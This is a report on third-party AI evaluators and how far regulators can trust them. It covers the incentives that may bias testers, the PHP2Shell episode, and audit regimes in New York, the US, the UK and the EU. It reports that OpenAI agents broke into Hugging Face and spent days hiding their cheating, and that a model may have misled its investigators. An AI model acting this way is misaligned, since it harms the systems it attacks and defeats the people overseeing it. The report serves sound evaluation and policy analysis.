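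| Outcome | Forecast on 21 October |
|---|---|
| Attackers crash large numbers of servers | Near-certain, already happening |
| Attackers extract passwords and other secrets from servers' memory | Plausible |
| Attackers reliably take over large numbers of servers | Hard, and not imminent everywhere |

The assessment added that a well-funded group might build a reliable attack on one or two common set-ups within days or weeks.

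*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare saw thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. Five days after the release, CrowdSec had counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attacks, with about 130 new ones a day, and had seen no sign of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, so it had little reason to play them down.

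Some attacks did work, and the serious harm came from targeted ones. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (28 October 2026) reports that China-linked hackers used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries and reached a network linked to the US government.

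That same week, on 23 October, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws. Two days later it withdrew the claim because it could not confirm that the attackers had got in through those flaws. The company deserves credit for correcting itself quickly and publicly, but it made the original claim while governments were deciding how alarmed to be.

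PwnDefend's main forecast was right for at least the first five days, and more accurate than the prevailing view. PwnDefend also said that attackers could crash servers using the most common modern set-up but not take them over. That looks wrong, because the head of Trail of Bits, a security-testing company, later said that the company's own unpublished attack worked on that set-up too. The forecast of mass crashes is hard to grade because the published figures count attempts rather than crashes.

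The fear continued after October. A November headline on *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) said the attack "ravages servers", which doesn't fit the counts from late October. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

The warnings may have helped prevent the attacks they predicted. The largest hosts had their fixes before the public did, and Whittaker thinks this probably prevented many break-ins. But attackers also hadn't taken over the large part of the internet that was still unpatched on 30 October, so the difficulty of the attack must explain much of the outcome, as Caspers suggested. The warnings also led Japanese banks and airlines to take services offline, which may have been sensible at the time but was an expensive response to a threat that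 most attackers couldn't carry out.

The episode is also weak evidence against the idea that ordinary attackers had caught up with Mythos by October. Specialists on the defending side built working attacks, and one start-up, Tolmo, said it did so in less than a day. If most criminals had similar tools and skill, the millions of attempts should have produced many more break-ins. A few groups may have been much further ahead, though. Amazon detected an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release, so someone had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

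Palo Alto Networks said that an autonomous platform stopping a major global attack within minutes might prove its "Year of the Defender" prediction. Foster (2026) reports in *Eternal Black October* that computer experts were calling October 2026 "Black October" because it was probably the worst month ever for computer security. Automatic filters helped with the PHP flaws, and CrowdSec says it blocked 17 addresses before the flaws were published. But defenders benefited mainly from months of quiet coordination between people and from flaws that turned out to be hard to exploit.

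## What pushes these firms to overstate or understate risk?

Security vendors mostly predicted more change than occurred, while the nonprofit METR did not foresee how much AI would speed up AI research. Both could be honest mistakes, but AI testers also face pressures that could bias their findings. These pressures depend on who pays the testers, what else they sell and who controls the evidence.

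| Pressure | How it works | Likely direction | Who feels it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The client decides whether to hire the tester again | Understates risk | Commercial testers, auditors and certifiers |
| Sales of protection | Worried customers buy more | Overstates risk | Security vendors, and testers that also sell monitoring |
| Access that the developer can withdraw | The tester avoids publishing anything that might cost it the next model | Understates risk, or leaves things out | Everyone who tests frontier models, including nonprofits |
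| Funders and staff who already fear catastrophe | They choose the questions and interpret ambiguous results | Overstates risk | Nonprofit evaluators and Apollo Research |

It is much easier to show that a tester has an incentive to bias its findings than to show that it has done so. A fee, a product to sell or a contract clause is enough to show the incentive. Showing actual bias would take something like an early draft with a harsher conclusion, or assessments of the same model by testers who differ only in who pays them.

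### Payment by the developer

If a firm tests frontier models for four developers that each pay it the same amount, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income. A certifier with 400 clients that pay equally would lose 0.25%. Testers of frontier models therefore have more to lose by annoying any single client.

Bias can arise even if every tester reports honestly. Some testers are stricter than others, and a developer that wants a favourable report can hire a lenient one. Over several years, the lenient firms grow and the strict ones shrink.

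Apollo Research's conflict-of-interest policy of November 2025 addresses part of this. Under the policy, Apollo refuses pay that depends on an evaluation's outcome, turns down work that would misrepresent its results, and bars staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest. It also promises to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. But such rules can't remove the hope of repeat work, because a client's decision to hire the firm again might still depend on what it found.

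Testers can reasonably argue that they have little reason to understate risk in private work. A developer that pays for red-teaming before a release usually wants to hear about faults while it can still fix them, and a tester that finds nothing is poor value. Testers also need a reputation for strictness, because few people would trust a favourable opinion from a lenient firm. The argument is weaker for published findings, since a developer can act on a private list of faults and still prefer a mild public summary.

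Developers don't always want mild findings, either. Curi notes that parts of today's evaluation system grew out of efforts to market new models, for example through their scores on coding and mathematics tests. A report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking may also impress customers. Irregular, which counts OpenAI among its customers, found that attackers could use GPT-6 Astra to threaten real systems. That finding was serious, but it also advertised the model's ability, so it is poor evidence for or against the idea that fees influence findings.

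A developer can also buy the tester. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a maker of red-teaming tools, subject to the usual closing conditions (OpenAI, 2026). It planned to build the tools into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. According to *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* (Webster and D'Angelo), the start-up had 23 staff, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on its tools.

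OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a conflict of interest, because Promptfoo's tools test models from many developers and OpenAI would now decide what the team works on. The tests could become easier on OpenAI's models than on its competitors'. The founders promised to keep the tools open source and keep supporting many providers. Outsiders can check open code to see whether a test treats two models alike, but they can't see which tests the team decided not to write. Neither announcement contains evidence about the purchase's effect on results.

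The prospect of a sale may also influence firms that OpenAI hasn't bought. Founders who hope to sell their company to a large developer have a reason not to antagonise the likely buyers. Doing so could reduce the price they get for the whole company, as well as lose them the next contract.

### Selling protection

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, showed how estimates of online threats could come out too high. It examined surveys that ask a sample of people how much they have lost to cybercrime, then scale the answers up to the whole population.

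Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so a survey's estimate of total losses depends on a handful of answers. If one person in a sample of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, the average loss rises by $50. Across a population of 200 million, that adds $10 billion to the estimate. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so no opposite error can cancel out an exaggerated claim. Florêncio and Herley found that one or two unverified answers could account for most of the estimated total.

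A company that sells protection can overstate risk without lying, because it has less reason to question a frightening number than a reassuring one. A similar case in AI security is the 60-second figure for attacks on cloud accounts, which rested on a single run.

Apollo Research now has products to sell as well as evaluations. It became a company in January 2026, which brought in investors and a separate product team. It was already asking developers for fees before then, so that conflict of interest predates the change. Apollo said demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, and said it intended to "build out and shape" that market. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might make such a change, and it paid the nonprofit a price set by an outside valuer for the intellectual property it took with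 it.

Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* describes the product, Watcher, as a monitoring tool for coding agents. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, Watcher treats these agents as "untrusted endpoints", enforces a company's rules on them, and shows security staff what each agent is doing. Apollo also wants to influence public policy. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* describes an office whose work will include studying what scheming means for government procurement and national security.

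Apollo's Hobbhahn told a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents on 30 September 2026 that AI systems were advancing faster than the tools to monitor and control them (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He called recent incidents "warning shots" and said that developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and preserving people's ability to inspect models' reasoning. Apollo sells evaluations and is building a monitoring product, so it would probably profit if Congress took this advice.

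However, sales don't seem to explain the warning. Apollo was publishing findings about scheming in 2024, well before it became a company. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit METR, gave equally alarming testimony at the same hearing. He told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking ability. Around 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, and agents then spent days trying to hide their cheating.

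Hobbhahn also passed up a chance to promote monitoring. When a senator asked how anyone could monitor models whose reasoning people can no longer read, he said that researchers had no reliable solution and that training other models to interpret the reasoning seemed "very brittle".

His choice of examples deserves more scepticism. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) supports the claim that capabilities are outpacing safety with a test in which Claude sped up the code for training a small model. It made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is one narrow task, and METR later found that Anthropic's models as a whole were improving only about twice as fast as before. Even if the numbers are right, they may give a listener an exaggerated idea of the general pace. Hobbhahn also cites a broader measure from Anthropic,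 that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but Anthropic has its own reasons to advertise what Claude can do.

Some companies that sell protection play down the novelty of AI attacks. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told the same senators that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, but not necessarily inventing new ways to attack them. Liu reports that his example was an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, a precaution that costs almost nothing. But Gaudette also said that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly, a problem that a company like Dragos can be paid to solve.

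### Access on the developer's terms

A developer that voluntarily gives outside testers access to its models can withdraw it. Testers who want to test the next model therefore have a reason to be careful about what they publish, whether or not they charge a fee.

The nonprofit METR disclosed an unusual amount about these pressures in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the source of its six-month forecast. It said at the top of the report that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. In a footnote, METR explained that both sides informally understood the review to be a check for confidential material. It said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, and that it was free to publish anything based only on access that was by then public.

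OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". This is good evidence that a developer had power over a finding, but METR says OpenAI did not use it. METR has an interest in saying so. Still, a tester anxious to please OpenAI would probably not have drawn attention to the arrangement, and OpenAI approved the text that describes it.

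Self-censorship would be much harder to detect. A tester who knows that the developer's lawyers will read a draft may leave out a troublesome sentence before anyone asks for its removal. Confidentiality can also hide reassuring evidence, such as the private information METR cited to support its 20-hour limit.

Developers also control the testing schedule. METR received a version of the model on 4 November 2025 and a later version on 7 November. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the later version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Hurried testing tends to understate what a model can do because it leaves less time for elicitation. METR's checks gave it no reason to think it had underestimated this model enough to change its conclusions.

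The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also depended on OpenAI for model credits. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, according to Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026), and TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the credits free.

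The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, far too many for three people to read in six days, so the investigators needed the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read them. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the output they received was deliberately misleading. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. TNW points out that the same company had supplied the tool, the funding and the subject of the inquiry.

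Free credits let the company under investigation influence how thorough the investigation can be, though they differ from the developer funding that METR refuses because an evaluator can hardly pay salaries with them. In this case, the credits don't seem to have made the report gentle. Painter told the Senate that the attack was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal that the agents had pursued. The possibility that GPT-5.6 Sol misled the investigators is a more serious weakness, and it would remain even if someone else had paid.

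Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said, without giving further details, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

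Korbak said he heard that OpenAI had dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said the three feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

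The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish someone for mishandling secrets, even if the secrets went to an evaluator. But if employees conclude that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, whatever OpenAI intended. The dismissals almost certainly came too late to affect METR's report, published six weeks earlier, but they could affect the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November, which depend partly on conversations with its staff.

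There is also evidence that evaluators can criticise developers without losing access. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access after METR criticised its February risk report. OpenAI chose METR as one of its embedded assessors less than three months after the report on Hugging Face. Developers may tolerate criticism more when they are under public pressure to appear open, as both were after the attack, so this tolerance might not last.

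### Funders and staff who already fear catastrophe

Many people who evaluate frontier models took up the work because they think AI could cause a catastrophe. Some have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has put a great deal of money into AI safety. Donors who fear a catastrophe may be more willing to fund an organisation that keeps finding dangers. Staff with the same fear may interpret a test result as evidence of a threat when others would suspect the test was faulty.

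Apollo Research reserves a board seat for an independent director, who is allowed to put the company's mission of reducing extreme risks ahead of other considerations, including profit. Apollo gave the seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In testimony for the same Senate hearing at which Hobbhahn spoke, Kokotajlo estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The arrangement should help Apollo resist pressure from clients, but it may also strengthen any tendency to expect the worst.

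Such beliefs affect which questions evaluators ask. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked at automated AI research and rogue replication because it saw them as steps towards an AI takeover. It left out misuse, persuasion and the effects of widespread use. However, it concluded that the risk of a takeover was very low over the next six months, which suggests that its fears did not decide its findings.

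Some of the donors work for AI developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the nonprofit received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all in unrestricted donations. Transluce received no money directly from developers, and by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, although its policy would allow them.

The direction of any resulting bias is hard to predict. Employees who donate to an evaluator may want stricter oversight of their own employers, or they may want the evaluator to be lenient. Transluce is also one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Its largest disclosed group of donors works at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so those donors could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

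Transluce addresses part of this problem by disclosing, alongside its findings, any funding from a developer's immediate competitors or their employees. It also bars people with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. This minimum rule would not automatically stop someone with a large stake in Anthropic from evaluating OpenAI, though staff must report possible conflicts and Transluce can take further steps. The 38% figure may also understate the connection, because it counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, not former employees.

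Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of these firms, examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum after it called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He gives examples of people who have moved between these organisations, their funders and AI companies. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum, has worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropy linked to effective altruism.

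Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a similar chain of charities and evaluators stood between the public and companies like BP and Shell. He also uses METR's own test for conflicts of interest against the field. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He expects the reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and former employees have sold their shares, but considers this beside the point because he objects to the structure and how it looks. He gives no example of these ties changing a finding.

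Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to the companies and to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR answered that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials say that AI research has always been a small community, and that former employees of developers are well placed to judge what models can do.

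That is a good defence of the evaluators' competence, but it doesn't answer Bak-Coleman, who questions whether the public will see them as independent. The critics have interests too. AI executives run the companies that would be evaluated, and the White House prefers the industry to police itself. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would replace evaluators whose ties to the companies are indirect with the companies' direct competitors.

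An evaluator could be both too close to AI companies and too frightened of AI. Someone can own shares in a developer and also think its products might end the world. The financial interest would push them to understate risk and the fear would push them to overstate it, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### Has any of this changed a finding?

Medical researchers can measure the influence of sponsors because they have so many studies to compare. A Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman links to found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. Far too few evaluations of frontier models have been published for a similar comparison.

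None of the cases above shows that a tester changed a conclusion about risk because of money, access or belief. These pressures most clearly affect what the public can check. For example, Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment left readers unable to judge METR's conclusion for themselves, but that doesn't show that the redactions affected the conclusion.

METR and Apollo are funded differently and both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so their results allow a rough comparison. They asked different questions, but both gave fairly reassuring answers about the model, some version of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Neither had ruled out such an attack. But if both missed a warning sign, fees can't explain why METR did. Limited access or inadequate tests are more likely causes.

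Apollo's opinions became more guarded after it took on investors, as its wording on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates. A firm eager to please developers would have become less guarded, so payment alone doesn't explain Apollo's record either. Apollo may be more cautious because it doubts what the tests can show, but caution also suits a company with a monitoring product to sell, and we can't tell from the wording alone which matters more.

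Forecasters can also underestimate AI without having a paying client. The volunteers in the AI Digest survey had no access to protect, yet they underestimated hacking scores by even more than Apollo's researchers did. The most likely explanation is that the pace of progress was hard to predict.

The security vendors' record fits their incentives better. In all five of their misses, HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks predicted more change than occurred. But the misses in the State of AI Report were also mostly errors of timing, so people who write annual lists of predictions may expect too much change in a single year. A better test would be to check whether vendors exaggerate the threats they sell protection against more than other threats, but these two companies made too few predictions about anything else.

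## Can regulators rely on third-party findings?

Because tests show only a lower bound on a model's ability, regulators can put more weight on an outside assessor's warning than on its reassurance. But regulators often need reassurance, because many of their decisions are about whether to allow something. How far they can trust it depends on the pressures on the assessor, the question it had to answer, what the developer let it see, and what happens after the assessment.

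### What a regulator needs

A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a model that knows a lot of biology needs to ask a specific question, because "Is it safe?" is too vague for any tester to answer. It could ask whether the model, with its safeguards on, helps people with a biology degree complete a particular laboratory task more often than an internet search does. The regulator also has to say in advance how big a difference would matter. If it lets the assessor choose the question, it may get a good answer to a question other than the one it needs answered. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, left out misuse, so it would not have helped this regulator.

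The test also has to resemble the way people will use the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations prompted models the way a user would ask a chatbot a question. Scores from such tests poorly predict how a model will perform as an agent that works alone for hours.

Evaluators need enough access to answer even a well-chosen question. For example, a tester may need a version of a model without its usual refusals to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous and less certain. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective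 Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers control the terms whether they invite evaluators or pay them, and some deadlines are very short. Assessors also need a method, so more access doesn't guarantee a useful result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out.

Regulators also have to compare results from different assessors. The software around a model can nearly double its score, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on programming problems. If one assessor tests a developer's model with basic software and another tests a competitor's with the best available, a regulator could easily restrict the wrong model. Results are also hard to compare over time when an assessor changes its tasks, as METR did in January 2026.

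Finally, someone must have a duty to act on the result, as the owner of a food factory does when an inspector finds salmonella. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that outsiders can't reliably tell whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

Most of the published test results available to regulators come from the developers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and traced 519 evaluations to the organisations that ran them. Developers ran 68% of these themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, and the same few appeared repeatedly.

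### What happened after 211 adverse findings

The most detailed evidence on whether anyone acts on outside findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in stages.

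| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met set criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate and public company response | 25 (14%) |
| Significant findings without one | 154 (86%) |

A finding counted as adverse only if it identified a model or developer, rested on empirical evidence, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Using those frameworks was sensible because it makes it harder for a developer to claim it had never considered the problem a risk.

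The definition of a response is stricter. The company must have taken a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It must also have documented the step publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

For example, an evaluator might report that a certain phrasing gets a model to write working ransomware. A month later, the developer retrains the model and the phrasing stops working. The study counts this as a response if the developer announces the change and credits the report, but not if it announces only "improved safeguards" or says nothing, even though the fix works just as well.

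Developers can have respectable reasons to keep quiet. A detailed description of a repair may help attackers get around it, and crediting an outsider may look like an admission of fault. So the figure of 86% is not the share of dangers that developers left in place. If they quietly fixed a share s of the 154 findings, the share they acted on is:

(25 + 154s) / 179

This is 14% if they fixed none of them, 57% if they fixed half and 100% if they fixed them all. We can't tell from public information which is closest to the truth. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that others can attribute and verify.

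For a regulator, though, a fix that nobody can see is only a little better than no fix, because the regulator can't check whether it works or tell which old findings still need attention.

Timing may also have lowered the response rate. Developers had less than four months to respond publicly to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared on 18 November. A developer that needed six months to retrain a model would look as if it had ignored the findings.

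The study documented governments using only 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in policy, and only one case involved binding action. That may reflect a lack of legal power more than a lack of interest. The EU, for example, could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, the last month the study covers.

These figures measure whether companies used the findings, not whether the findings were accurate. A company that ignored a false alarm counts the same as one that ignored a real danger. A company may also add a filter because it is cheap and good for publicity, so its response doesn't prove that the assessor was right.

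A grader can't use the unanswered findings to check accuracy either, because if no harm follows, the assessor may have raised a false alarm or the developer may have fixed the problem without announcing it.

The study also combines commercial assurance firms' published work with that of governments, universities and nonprofits, so it is not a record of the firms alone. It leaves out findings that testers share only with their clients. Developers may well fix more of the faults reported privately, because they paid to hear about them before release.

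Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which favours wider outside access. His views could have affected the results slightly, because the coders had to judge whether each response was "proportionate". But even if they had been too strict about 20 of the 154 findings, 75% would still have no adequate public response.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires automated hiring tools to undergo a yearly bias audit by an outside auditor. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The employer or the tool's seller chooses and pays the auditor, who must not have helped develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in either company.

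The law clearly defines what the auditor must measure. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Because every auditor calculates the same ratio, readers can at least roughly compare the results.

However, Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking the local law. Other discrimination laws still apply, so publishing a low ratio could give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

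Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fit that description. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may believe that its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

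The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the state's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not be violations, because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty establishing which tools the law covered. Even so, the gap is too large for borderline cases to explain all of it.

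The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation, so a year's fines could exceed $500,000. But large fines have little effect if the enforcer rarely looks for violations, and an employer with an embarrassing ratio would have had good reason not to disclose it.

Some people in the industry see compulsory audits as the obvious fix for weak demand. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* reports on interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, in which practitioners said that without regulation, companies have too little incentive to adopt assurance. One interviewee, who worked on certifying audits, thought widespread mandates would be the simplest way to make assurance a profession. New York's experience suggests that a mandate also needs an enforcer that can find out who is covered,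 and consequences for bad results.

### Who chooses, who pays and who acts

Three recent arrangements, in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, give outside assessors a larger role but mostly let companies choose their assessors.

| | White House accord | UK roadmap | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The developer | Whoever wants an assessment | The developer, though the European Commission can appoint its own experts under the AI Act |
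| Who pays? | The developer, presumably | Whoever orders the assessment | Normally the developer |
| Who sees the result? | A committee of the company's board | Whoever the contract allows | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public in some cases |
| What follows a bad result? | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem, with no legal penalty | Nothing automatic | The developer must reduce the risk, and the Commission can restrict the model or impose a fine |

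#### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The companies were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page text sets out four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models don't break into computer systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the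 controls are working. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company deals with what they find.

The fourth layer at least gives someone a duty to act, while no one had such a duty for most of the findings in the Belfer study. But the committee is part of the company, and Mascellino's account mentions no duty to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government, so a regulator might never see it. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

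How far regulators can rely on an audit also depends on what the auditor checked. Testing whether a company's controls work is different from testing whether its model is dangerous. Suppose a company sets an alarm to go off only when a model copies itself to another computer. An auditor who tests only the alarm could report that it works even if the model is causing harm in some other way.

In December the companies agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

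The order of these deadlines is awkward. Companies can hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The board committees may meet before any audit is complete. Each company could also set a different internal standard, so six favourable reports might not be comparable.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess developers, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that tests a narrow set of controls, some of which it helped to design, and reports favourably on them. Customers may take that report as an endorsement of the whole system.

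Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would probably gain if the government required accreditation. That is a reason to be sceptical of the proposed remedy, but the gap in the accord is real. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, and people with Schellman's background know how to examine internal controls and supporting evidence, but Desai concedes that neither kind of expertise automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

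#### The UK roadmap

The UK government has focused on improving the supply of assessors. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, a commentary on its roadmap for third-party assurance, describes three ways the government hopes to raise quality: recognised credentials for individual assessors, certification of their methods, and accreditation of firms by UKAS, the national accreditation body. There is also an £11 million fund for developing new tests, and a consortium is to work on ethics, skills and access to information.

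The roadmap doesn't require anyone to have an AI system assessed. A company that wants an assessment chooses and pays the assessor, and the two decide together what to disclose. If the result is bad, the company can ignore it, subject to other laws. *Auditing AI Without Illusions* warns that companies that care about their reputation will bear the cost while others avoid it.

The roadmap also has no standard set of tests and no common format for reports. Accreditation could give a regulator more confidence that an assessor is competent, but the regulator may still be unable to compare reports from two competent assessors. New York, by contrast, had a common measure and a legal requirement but little effective enforcement.

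The UK government tests many frontier models itself through AISI, so it relies less on assurance firms for knowledge of those models than for knowledge of the ordinary systems that police forces, hospitals and councils buy.

#### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta declined to sign it at the time and would have to show compliance another way.

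The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risks. Developers that sign the code agree to test these models themselves and to have independent external evaluators test them too. A developer can do without external evaluators only if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

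This second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives the developer some control over whether outside testing happens. A company that offers little money or time may attract no suitable applicants.

Access is another weak point. Charnock and colleagues note that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The vague wording lets the regulator expect more as testing methods improve, but until it does, the developer can decide that a few days with the finished model are enough.

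The code differs from the American accord mainly in who receives the results. A developer that signs the code sends a report on each model's risks, along with any available reports from outside evaluators, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may get only a summary, and only where publishing it would help people assess or reduce the risks.

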